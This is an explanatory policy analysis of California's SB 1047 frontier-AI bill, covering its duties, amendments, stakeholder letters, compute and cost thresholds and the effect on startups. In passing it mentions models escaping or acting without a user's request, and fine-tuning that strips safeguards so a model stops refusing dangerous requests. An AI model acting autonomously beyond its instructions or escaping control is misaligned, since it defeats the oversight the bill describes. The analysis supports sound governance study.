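# The arguments for and against California's SB 1047

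## What the bill required and which version each side was arguing about

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) was a California bill on AI safety. Its full name was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, and it would have required companies that train the most expensive AI models to publish a plan for preventing catastrophes, test their models, and pay for yearly audits. The state's Attorney General could have sued companies that didn't comply. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill on February 7, 2024. Both houses of the legislature passed it in late August, but it never became law.

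SB 1047's wording changed a great deal. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists ten amended versions between the introduced bill and the one sent to the governor. People wrote for and against the bill at nearly every stage, so an objection that was fair in April could be out of date by September.

### The technical terms

An AI model of the kind at issue is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. During training, a computer works through enormous amounts of text or other data and repeatedly adjusts the weights. Developers measure this work in single arithmetic operations, called floating-point operations (FLOP), and call the total the training compute. The bill's figure was 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A data centre just big enough to count as a "computing cluster" under the bill,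 with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second, would need about eleven and a half days at full speed to perform that many.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) defines frontier models as the largest and most powerful AI systems in development, so which models qualify changes over time. In its June analysis of SB 1047, the committee (2024) estimated that the most advanced models at the time had used roughly a tenth of the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, so the bill would at first have applied to no known model.

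Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on extra data, and it can take far less data than the original training. The same June analysis used leaked figures suggesting that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, was trained on about 13 trillion tokens (fragments of words). OpenAI says fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour at 50 to 100 examples, or around 200,000 tokens. The leaked figure may be off, but even a large error would leave a very wide gap.

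A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and sell access to the model, or it can publish the weights. Anyone can download, run and fine-tune a model with published weights, called an open-weight model, and the developer has no practical way to recall the copies. Most people in the 2024 debate called such models "open source." Outsiders can inspect an open-weight model, unlike a closed one, but they can also remove its safeguards.

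### The final text

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), in the version that reached the governor, placed nearly all its duties on the developer of a "covered model". A model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the developer reasonably estimated that the computing would cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. The compute figure matched the one in the White House's 2023 executive order on AI, according to Inside Global Tech, a blog of the law firm Covington. The dollar figure served to leave small companies out. From 2027 a state body, the Government Operations Agency, would have set the compute figure, but it could not have extended the law to less expensive models because the dollar figure changed only with inflation.

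A company that fine-tuned somebody else's covered model became a developer only if it used at least 3 x 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them. Otherwise it had no duties under the bill, and the original developer kept certain duties for "covered model derivatives". These were unmodified copies, copies changed by means other than fine-tuning, copies combined with other software, and some fine-tuned copies. Read literally, the last category covered only copies whose fine-tuning stayed within 3 x 10^25 operations yet cost more than $10 million, which leaves out the cheap fine-tuning most people do. The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model. Since the developer's testing had to address later modifications of any kind, the drafting slip might have mattered little in practice.

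The bill's requirements centered on the risk of "critical harm". This term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it. Harm on the same scale counted if a model caused it while acting with limited human oversight and in a way that would be a crime for a person. Other harm of comparable gravity counted too. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable.

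**Before training**, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by attackers with great skill and resources. It had to be able to carry out a prompt "full shutdown", meaning a stop to the training and to every copy under its own control. It also had to adopt a safety and security protocol, the written plan on which most of the other duties depended. The protocol had to:

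- lay out protections that would satisfy the developer's duty of reasonable care, the ordinary legal standard of what a reasonable person would do in the same situation;
- state its requirements concretely enough for an outsider to check whether staff had followed them;
- identify a procedure for testing the model and its derivatives, and explain how that procedure dealt with later modifications;
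- describe when the developer would order a shutdown, and how it could change the protocol itself.

The developer had to make senior staff responsible for compliance, review the protocol every year, and publish it. It could redact the published version only to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information, and the Attorney General could ask for the full version. The developer could choose its own security measures and tests.

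**Before use or release**, the developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep records of its tests detailed enough for others to repeat them. It also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to ensure that people could trace the model's actions, and any critical harm from them, back to the model. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. This wording covered in-house use, a point that the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) had found unclear in the July text. The developer judged the risk itself and needed no official's approval to release the model, but the Attorney General could contest its judgement in court.

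Once a model was in use, the bill required the developer to have an outside auditor check compliance every year, starting January 1, 2026, and to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign a statement of compliance within 30 days of the model's first use or release and every year after that. The statement had to include an assessment of the critical harms the model might cause and of the chance that the protocol would fail to prevent them.

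The developer also had to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the Attorney General within 72 hours. The term covered theft or escape of the weights, a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, unauthorised use to cause critical harm, and a model acting on its own without a user's request. These events were reportable only if they demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

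The bill protected employees who took concerns to the Attorney General or the state Labor Commissioner, if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the safety rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The second ground applied to any model, covered or not, even if the employer had broken no law. "Employee" included contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. Operators of large computing clusters also had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and had to be able to shut down those customers' resources.

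**Enforcement** was mainly up to the Attorney General, who could bring a civil suit. A developer that broke the safety rules faced a civil penalty only if the violation caused death, bodily injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, that comes to about $10 million and then $30 million, far less than the damages after a real catastrophe. The Attorney General could also seek damages, and could ask for an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it) without first showing that anyone had been hurt.

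To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, how closely the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated its model's risks. None of these factors would have been conclusive.

### What changed between June and August 2024

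Most of the changes to the bill came in two rounds of amendment. The first came out of the June hearing in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Until then, the bill had contained a "limited duty exemption", which let a developer avoid most of the duties by certifying, before training a model, that it would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, since a company cannot test a model that does not exist yet. The Chamber overstated the problem when it argued that the rule stopped developers from training frontier models altogether, because the exemption was optional and a company that could not claim it could still train under the full set of duties. The committee agreed that the timing was confusing and also saw little sense in exempting some of the largest models, so it removed the exemption.

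The second and larger round of amendments came on August 15. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* (2024) reported that the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill that day with changes proposed by Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models) and others. The new wording appeared in the August 19 text, and one more amended version followed on August 22. The table compares the California Legislature's July 3 text with the final one. The middle column describes the July text, except in the first row.

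| Matter | June and July text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption before training | Available until the June amendments | None |
| Standard for the protocol | "Reasonable assurance" that the developer will not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid producing one |
| Ban on release | Unreasonable risk that the model "can" cause or enable critical harm | Unreasonable risk that it "will" cause or materially enable it |
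| Yearly filing | Certification under penalty of perjury | Signed statement of compliance, no perjury clause |
| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | No Division; a few tasks go to the existing Government Operations Agency under a nine-member board |
| Civil penalties on developers | For any violation from 2026, with or without harm | For safety violations, only after harm or at imminent risk |
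| Injunctions | Only for a model that has caused harm or poses an imminent risk; may order shutdown or deletion | No such condition; no mention of shutdown or deletion |
| Fine-tuning that creates a new developer | 3 x 10^25 operations, at any cost | The same, and more than $10 million |
| Full shutdown | Covered models, with no limit to those the developer controls | Only models and copies the developer controls |
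| Protocol | Copy to the Division | Redacted copy published |
| Audits | From 2028 | From 2026, under binding state rules |

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, explained the August changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He wrote that "reasonable care" was the most common standard in existing liability law and suited a technology whose failures nobody can fully foresee. The July text had instead required "reasonable assurance," which it expressly defined as less than certainty. The older standard tied the protocol to a result, a model without unreasonable risk, while the new one concerns how the developer behaved.

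Some rows show the August amendments making the bill stricter. They moved audits two years earlier and let the public see documents that would have gone only to a state office. The injunction change is the hardest to reconcile with calling the amendments a plain retreat, because it removed an explicit requirement of harm or imminent risk. Calvin presented this as a simplification that kept the bar high, since California courts already grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. That is a fair account of the general law, but the final text left companies relying on judges for a protection that the July text had put in writing.

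The shutdown row settles a summer-long argument over kill switches in published models. In June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told open-source developers they could "rest easy" because the shutdown duty applied only to models that a developer controlled. But the July definition applied that limit only to derivatives, not to covered models themselves. The bill's wording therefore gave some support to the worry about kill switches until August, but none afterwards.

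### The two camps and the dates of their letters

The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, an AI advocacy group. Supporters included prominent AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the labour union SEIU California, and a number of small AI companies. Opponents included the California and US Chambers of Commerce, the trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the startup incubator Y Combinator, and several members of Congress. Google and Meta raised concerns in letters to Wiener, and OpenAI wanted regulation left to the federal government, according to a Reuters story in ThePrint. Anthropic moved from conditional opposition to qualified support.

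The earliest objections apply least to the final bill. On April 5, CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce, objected that the bill required a "positive safety determination" before training, a forerunner of the exemption that lawmakers dropped in June. Its June submission added the risk of criminal liability, which ended in August when lawmakers removed the perjury clause. Its other objections still applied after all the amendments. They were that AI safety is a federal matter, that the law should regulate risky uses rather than the technology, and that developers should not be held responsible for what other people do with their models.

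A second group of letters addressed the July text, which created a new regulator, included a perjury clause and allowed penalties even where no harm had occurred. In its "support if amended" letter of July 23, Anthropic (2024) asked the state to stop prescribing what a protocol must contain and to hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) opposed the bill "as currently drafted" in a letter dated August 2. Representative Zoe Lofgren's critical letter to Wiener, published by House Science Committee Democrats, is dated August 7. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in the best-known letter in support, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, which has the same date. If the July text was the bare minimum, their endorsement does not automatically extend to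 the later version, which had no dedicated regulator and narrower penalties.

Letters written after the August 15 amendments best show what people objected to in the final bill. On August 19, House Science Committee Democrats (2024), who had written to Governor Gavin Newsom on the day of the amendments, wrote to the Assembly's Speaker. They said the changes added flexibility and clarity, but they still saw substantial problems in the bill's "underlying construct". Two days later, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh" its costs, though it was not certain. It put the new text about halfway between the old bill and its own proposal. It still disliked the 72-hour deadline, the breadth of the whistleblower rules, the identity checks on cloud customers, and the power to seek injunctions before any harm. In a letter dated August 22, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked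 for a veto, arguing that the requirements were premature and duplicated federal work (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024).

Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, dismissed the amendments as "window dressing" in a post that SC Media quoted. That is hard to defend as a description of the text, because the amendments removed the proposed regulator and limited most penalties to cases of harm or imminent danger. It is more accurate from the viewpoint of an opponent who objected to the state regulating models at all, since no amendment changed that.

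Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, with concern about which models it covered among his reasons.

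## Did the cost and compute thresholds track risk? Models on either side of the line

SB 1047 sorted AI models by the computing that went into making them, whatever the finished model could or couldn't do.

A compute threshold can be applied before training, when several of the bill's duties began. At that point there is no model to test and there are no users to count, but a developer knows roughly how much computing it is about to buy. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes this argument for using compute, among others. Compute is also easy to calculate, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the developer's secrets. A developer can't easily reduce it without ending up with a worse model. And because compute rises with the size of the budget, a high threshold exempts small companies and universities.

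Compute is only loosely linked to danger. Across models of different sizes, researchers find that training with more compute lowers a model's "loss", the size of its errors when it predicts text. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models are usually easier to misuse. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, say that none of these correlations is perfect and call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

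### The line in dollars

A model had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million, and which condition mattered depended on the price of computing. The conversion is simple:

cost = operations ÷ (useful operations per second × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The H100, Nvidia's main training chip in 2024, can in theory perform just under 10^15 operations a second at the usual precision. Real training runs lose much of that to waiting and moving data, so 4 x 10^14 useful operations a second is a fair assumption. At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours, which cost $139 million at $2 an hour. Any model over the compute threshold would therefore also have been well over the $100 million cost threshold.

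Below about $1.44 an hour, the dollar threshold determines whether the law covers a model. At $1 an hour, $100 million buys 1.44 x 10^26 operations, so a developer could train a model with 1.4 x 10^26 and stay outside the law. Heim and Koessler also put the cost of 10^26 operations below $100 million, at $70 million. Although they assumed a higher price of $1.80 an hour, which they called rather optimistic, their total implies that each chip does more useful work, around 7 x 10^14 operations a second. So even in 2024, reasonable people could disagree about whether training a model with exactly 10^26 operations would cost close to $100 million. The bill left developers to assess the cost themselves, but required them to do so reasonably and use average cloud prices.

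The price of computing was also falling. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that pace, the $139 million run would cost $100 million after about a year, and by the end of 2028, $100 million would buy roughly 3 x 10^26 operations. The bill raised the dollar figure with inflation and never lowered it, so the amount of computing needed to reach the threshold would have risen each year, even if no one had decided that larger models had become safer.

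### Models against the line

A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per parameter (weight) per token of training text. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 x 10^25 operations. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released that December, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, a design known as a mixture of experts. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives an estimate of 3.3 x 10^24 operations.

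OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated it at a tenth of the bill's threshold, or about 10^25 operations, while Andreessen Horowitz thought it had probably passed 3 x 10^25. The costs in the table use the conversion above, at $2 an hour.

| Model | Training operations | Share of 10^26 | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
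| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 x 10^24 | 3% | $5 million |
| GPT-4 (rough estimates) | 1 to 3 x 10^25 or more | 10 to 30% or more | $14 to $42 million or more |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 x 10^25 | 38% | $53 million |
| A model exactly at the compute line | 10^26 | 100% | $139 million |

None of these would have been a covered model. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) write that at the end of 2024 they knew of no model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but knew of about 20 trained with more than 10^25, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act.

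Andreessen Horowitz misread one of the bill's thresholds when it told Wiener that at least three existing models exceeded it. The firm compared the compute used in the original training of GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Llama 3.1 405B with the figure of 3 x 10^25, which applied only to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered.

The firm's prediction that the numbers would grow was better supported. Training compute for leading models had been rising about fourfold a year. If that pace continued from Llama 3.1, the largest runs would have crossed 10^26 operations in the spring of 2025 and reached 10^27 around the end of 2026. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with more added each year than the year before. It raises the concern that governments won't be able to keep up with so many. SB 1047 would have had less of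 this problem, because a model trained at the end of 2028 might have needed 3 x 10^26 operations to reach the bill's $100 million cost threshold.

DeepSeek-V3 is the hardest model to reconcile with the thresholds. DeepSeek reported that the final training run cost $5.6 million, close to what the conversion gives. The model used one-thirtieth of the threshold compute and cost one-eighteenth of the threshold amount. Yet in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the expert study that Newsom requested at the time of the veto, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) counted its companion model R1 among the most capable in the world in March 2025.

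*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) points out that the widely quoted $5.6 million budget for V3 leaves out the cost of training R1, a stronger model that DeepSeek partly distilled into V3 by training V3 on its outputs. A fuller account would narrow the gap to the $100 million line, but nobody knows by how much. V3's strong results on general tests also don't prove that it could have helped anyone cause a critical harm. But the case does show that, within three months of the veto, a company could get close to the leading models with a small fraction of the bill's compute threshold.

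### How a smaller model catches up

Better algorithms and cleaner data explain part of this. Each year developers need less compute to reach the same level of ability, so a fixed number of operations produces a more capable model. The Assembly committee anticipated this in June 2024. It thought GPT-4 was unlikely to be capable of a critical harm, but "not unthinkable" that a model trained with 10^25 operations one day would be.

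Distillation can reduce the compute needed still further. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing an existing model can cut training compute by a factor of up to about ten, so a student model trained with 10^25 operations might match one that took 10^26 from scratch. The bill's final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), required the developer's testing procedure to address the chance that somebody would use a covered model to create "another covered model" in a dangerous way, but a distilled model below the line would not have been covered. The text also had no rule on whether the teacher model's training compute counted towards the student's total.

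A model can also get better results from extra computing while people use it, by writing out long chains of reasoning or producing a hundred answers and picking the best. Pistillo and Villalobos calculate that using 100 to 1,000 times the efficient amount of computing this way can usually make up for about 100 times less in training. The possible savings are larger for mathematics and coding, but they take 100,000 to a million times as much computing per answer. A company serving millions of customers could hardly afford that, but an attacker who needs only a few good answers might. A threshold based on training misses this computing, which is a bigger problem for a law about catastrophic misuse than for one about ordinary products.

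Heim and Koessler knew about such techniques and cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be worth 5 to 20 times more training compute. Five times Llama 3.1's training compute would exceed 10^26. They argue that regulators can leave a margin when they set the threshold, and that smaller models don't leap several generations ahead because the same techniques also improve the largest ones. This view was reasonable in the summer of 2024 but looked weaker a year later, when Bommasani and colleagues listed the shift of computing from training to use among the developments that had made the known problems worse.

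Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards its successes, raises the question of which compute should count toward a threshold. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only the first large training run, because in 2024 the later stages usually took about 1 percent as much compute, and 14 percent in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. If developers put a much larger share into reinforcement learning, a threshold that followed this advice would miss that compute. SB 1047 probably avoided this problem. It defined "fine-tuning" only for models that were already covered, so the natural reading is that everything a developer did to a model before that point counted as training. The bill left unclear what would happen if one company trained a model with 6 x 10^25 operations and another company added the same again.

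*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes falling compute requirements as the most widely discussed structural threat to any rule based on compute. It also lists as threats distillation, computing done when a model is used, and fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in the original training.

### The fine-tuning gap

The bill's second threshold, 3 x 10^25 operations for fine-tuning someone else's covered model, matched the behaviour it was meant to cover much less closely. The Assembly committee contrasted it with the about 200,000 tokens that, according to OpenAI, are enough to start changing a model's behaviour.

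Fine-tuning a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B on 200,000 tokens takes about 4.9 x 10^17 operations, at six per parameter per token. The fine-tuning threshold is some 60 million times higher. The smaller job needs about twenty minutes of chip time, or 70 cents at $2 an hour, although a model that large has to be spread over many chips. Reaching the threshold would cost about $42 million at the same rate. The extra condition that lawmakers added in August, a fine-tuning cost above $10 million, therefore made no difference at 2024 prices. It would have mattered only if chip time cost less than about 48 cents an hour.

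A few hundred examples may be enough to make a model stop refusing dangerous requests, but teaching it new abilities takes much more. Pistillo and Villalobos found that fine-tuning raised general performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2 percent, only once it reached 14.4 percent of the original training compute. They suggest counting fine-tuning that uses more than 15 percent. For a model trained with just over 10^26 operations, that would be 1.5 x 10^25, half the bill's figure of 3 x 10^25. For one trained with 10^27, it would be 1.5 x 10^26, five times the bill's figure. If the threshold was meant to identify a company that had made a substantially more capable model, it was roughly right for the first covered models.

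The thresholds could not identify a company or person who had stripped out a model's safeguards. The bill addressed that danger by requiring the original developer to account for later modifications in its testing. The committee wrote that the developer would have to guarantee the model's safety against fine-tuning with up to nearly a third of the initial compute, and that "it is not clear that this is possible". The final text required reasonable care instead of a guarantee, which eased the legal problem but did not make it technically easier to protect a model against fine-tuning.

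### Hooker's critique and the case for a first filter

The fullest argument against compute thresholds, Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), came out while the bill was before the legislature. It concludes that existing thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". At the time, Hooker headed Cohere For AI, the research arm of a company that builds language models. Cohere turned the essay into a briefing for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds*.

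Part of Hooker's evidence concerns small models. On a public leaderboard, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years. Llama 3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, a model more than twenty times its size. But these comparisons are based on size, while the bill would have counted the operations used in training, which increase when a developer trains a small model on more text. The leaderboard also measured general skill, so a high score is weak evidence that a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks.

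Hooker's argument about prediction is harder to answer. Scaling laws forecast loss fairly well but forecast particular abilities badly, and legislators need to know about those abilities. The forecasts are sometimes based on fewer than 100 models. Code generation has followed a fairly regular curve, but many other skills have not. Hooker therefore finds no scientific justification for choosing 10^26 over a larger or smaller number. Nobody supplied one for SB 1047 either. The bill's figure was convenient because it matched the federal executive order's and exceeded the training compute of every model then known.

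Hooker also wanted governments to state which future risks justified the extra scrutiny. SB 1047 did that in its definition of critical harm. Hooker's examples of small models that produce toxic text or leak private data are weak evidence against the bill because it wasn't about those harms.

Heim and Koessler accept most of the technical criticism but draw a different conclusion from it. They would use compute to select models for closer examination, then base the developer's obligations on what that examination finds. They compare this with American environmental rules, under which officials first check whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level and carry out a full risk assessment only if it does.

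SB 1047 followed this plan in part. A developer had to test any model above the threshold, and the bill banned release only if the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. But the threshold also triggered requirements for yearly audits, a shutdown capability and strong security against theft, which a developer could not drop even if its tests found nothing. The EU's AI Act lets a company argue that a model above its threshold poses no systemic risk. The closest equivalent in SB 1047 was the limited duty exemption, which lawmakers removed in June. Heim and Koessler do allow compute alone to trigger some precautions, provided that developers can stop taking them once they prove unnecessary.

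*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, observes that the most advanced language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in them first. DeepSeek-V3 is compatible with this, since it came close to abilities that larger models already had. If the pattern holds, the bill would have put testing where a dangerous ability was likely to appear first, but would have done much less once smaller developers reproduced that ability, perhaps a year or two later. The early warning would have given others time to prepare, though that is a much smaller benefit than tracking risk.

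### Newsom's objection

Newsom (2024) argued in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous", he wrote.

A dangerous model below the thresholds is most plausible in biology. Heim and Koessler report that AI tools built for a single job, such as predicting the shape of a protein, generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models. On that basis, such a tool might take 10^24 operations to train, at a cost of about $1.4 million, and SB 1047 would not have covered it. A general threshold low enough to cover it would also have covered many harmless models.

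An alternative is to set a separate threshold for biology, as the federal government did in the 2023 executive order, which set one at 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Hooker notes that the protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded this threshold by a factor of six without seeming any more dangerous than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data under half of the total. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether compute thresholds make sense for biological models at all, because data quality matters much more to their capabilities.

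So Newsom was right that the bill had a gap and that it might involve small models, although he named none. But the gap is a weaker reason for a veto, because failing to cover a small model does not make a large one safer, and the veto placed no duties on either. One provision would have helped a little with small models by letting staff at a company with a covered model report a severe risk from any of its other models.

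Newsom also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them, whether or not the system worked in a high-risk setting. This objection applies poorly to catastrophic misuse, because an attacker could ask for help from the same model that summarises a customer's emails, and the developer can't know in advance which request will come. It would be a sound objection to a law on hiring or lending decisions, where the use creates the danger.

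A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law on frontier AI. In its analysis of that bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes amendments that excluded models below a compute threshold and raised the revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million. Newsom evidently found a compute threshold acceptable, at least in a law without compulsory audits.

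### Could the state have updated the line?

Supporters answered much of this by saying that the numbers could change. The final text required the Government Operations Agency to issue new compute figures by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, with the approval of the new Board of Frontier Models. The agency had to consider how much compute had gone into covered models found likely to cause critical harm, similar thresholds in federal law, and the views of academics, companies and open-source developers. If it issued no new figures, the original ones stayed in force.

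If the agency had learned that models like DeepSeek-V3 were dangerous, lowering the compute threshold to 3 x 10^24 operations would not have brought them under the bill. A model also had to cost more than $100 million to train, and the agency could not change that figure. Even a model trained with 10^25 operations would have reached $100 million only if a chip-hour cost $14.40. At $2 an hour, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to about 7.2 x 10^25 operations could have covered more models, but lowering it further would have added none. Below $1.44 an hour, any reduction from 10^26 would have had no effect.

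The same was true of fine-tuning. At $2 an hour, the $10 million condition would have prevented the agency from covering fine-tuning that used less than about 7 x 10^24 operations, which is still about 15 million times the committee's example.

Raising the threshold would have worked. The committee also considered that models of 10^26 operations might turn out to be harmless, in which case the state would not want to spend time on them. Heim and Koessler describe better algorithms as a reason to move a threshold in either direction, down because smaller training runs become more capable, and up because the threshold covers more small organisations. SB 1047 resolved this conflict in advance in favour of small organisations. The committee acknowledged this and said the legislature might have to act again if models of 10^26 operations became both cheap and dangerous.

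Andreessen Horowitz argued that the July text put no guardrails on the regulator's power to change which models were covered, and that more and more startups could be drawn in. But the June amendments had already given the regulator criteria to follow, and the minimum training cost kept it from extending coverage to startups' cheaper newly trained models. The more serious problem was that the agency could do little in response to evidence that cheaper models were unsafe, though it could respond to evidence that large models were safe.

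### What could replace or supplement compute

Bommasani and colleagues sort possible thresholds into four kinds, based on the developer (its staff or revenue), the cost of the model (including compute), the capabilities the model shows in tests, or its effect on the world (such as its number of users). They advise against using compute alone but accept it as an easy first filter. They are more sceptical of general measures of company size, citing DeepSeek as a small organisation with an influential and potentially risky model. SB 53's revenue threshold fits poorly with that advice.

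They find tests of dangerous abilities more promising, because these assess the danger directly. But a developer gets the results only after training, which is too late for a rule about protecting the model during training, and experts have not agreed on which tests to trust. User numbers are available even later, and the developer of an open-weight model may never know them. Hooker proposes combining several measures into an index and examining the top 5 to 10 percent of models each year. That would keep the number of models manageable, but a developer could not be sure before training whether its model would be included.

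The EU's AI Act mixes these approaches. Its threshold of 10^25 operations creates a presumption, and officials can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its test results or having at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert them to a model that the numerical thresholds don't cover. Bommasani and colleagues approve of this flexibility and recommend that any law let officials replace the measure as well as the number, whereas SB 1047 let them change only the number.

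A smaller repair would have been to let either cost or compute trigger the law's requirements, where SB 1047 required both. Casper and colleagues recommend this so that a developer can't escape by keeping one of them low. They also want developers to count the training of any teacher model they built themselves, to file an itemised account, and to leave out work done purely for safety, so that they can't lower their totals by skipping it. These changes would have made the thresholds harder to evade, but would not have covered a model that was cheap to make.

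An earlier draft of SB 1047 tried to cover such models. Pistillo and Villalobos quote the text of May 16, 2024, which also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained in 2024 with more than 10^26 operations. In principle, this accounted for both better algorithms and distillation, since a model that was cheap to train would still have counted if it performed well enough. The clause was gone by the June hearing. It would have been awkward to apply anyway, because no known model trained in 2024 had used that much compute, so there would have been nothing to compare a new model with.

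## Would the bill have burdened startups? Four companies tested against its text

SB 1047's thresholds also determined which companies it would cover, and opponents said these would include startups. In June 2024, Y Combinator organised a letter against the bill. More than 140 founders of AI startups signed it, according to Geek News Central (2024). Wiener (2024) replied on July 1 that the bill did not apply to startups.

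The table applies the bill's text to four invented companies. At the chip price used earlier, $2 an hour, a dollar buys about 7.2 x 10^17 operations. The last two columns show whether a regulator could have brought each company under the law from 2027 by lowering the compute thresholds.

| Company | Operations bought | Final text, at first | Final text, from 2027 | July text, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
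| Builds an app on a rented model | None | Outside | No | No |
| Spends $2 million on fine-tuning | 1.4 x 10^24 | Outside | No | Yes |
| Spends $12 million on fine-tuning | 8.6 x 10^24 | Outside | Yes | Yes |
| Spends $150 million on training | 1.1 x 10^26 | Covered | Already covered | Already covered |

### The four companies under the final text

**The app company** trains no models, so it is not a "developer" under the definitions in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). Its product may combine a covered model with other software, which creates a covered model derivative, but the duties stay with whoever trained the model. A large lab also couldn't have made the app company take on the lab's liability in return for access, because the bill voided such contract terms. But if the app company worked as a contractor for a covered developer, the bill would have barred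 it from preventing its staff from reporting dangers to the state or punishing them for doing so.

**The $2 million fine-tuner** would have had no duties as a developer, because it uses about 5 percent of the compute in the bill's fine-tuning threshold and spends a fifth of the $10 million minimum.

**The $12 million fine-tuner** is a closer case. It spends more than the $10 million minimum but falls well short of the compute threshold. Reaching 3 x 10^25 operations would cost about $42 million, or about $21 million on Heim and Koessler's lower estimate. The original developer would have stayed responsible for the fine-tuned copy. As Calvin explains, the August amendments counted only a company's own work, so fine-tuning by others before the company downloaded the model would not have counted toward its total.

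Cheaper chips could have changed the result. At about 58 cents per chip-hour, $12 million buys 3 x 10^25 operations. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, prices would fall to that level in a little under four years.

**The $150 million company** would barely have been covered. At an average cloud price of $2 an hour, its budget buys 8 percent more than the threshold of 10^26 operations, but at $2.20 it would have fallen below the threshold. As a covered company, it would have had the full set of duties, and the maximum civil penalty for a violation that hurt somebody would have been $15 million the first time and $45 million after that.

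Such a company could conceivably be a startup. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that even early-stage AI startups routinely had training costs above $100 million, but as evidence it cited startups that had raised more than that from investors, not startups that had spent it on computing for one model. By the same conversion, Meta's largest model of July 2024 took about $53 million of computing. Still, some young companies had the money. Fortune (2024) reported at the time of the veto that World Labs, the startup of the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had raised $230 million. Spending about two thirds of that on a $150 million training run would have been bold but plausible.

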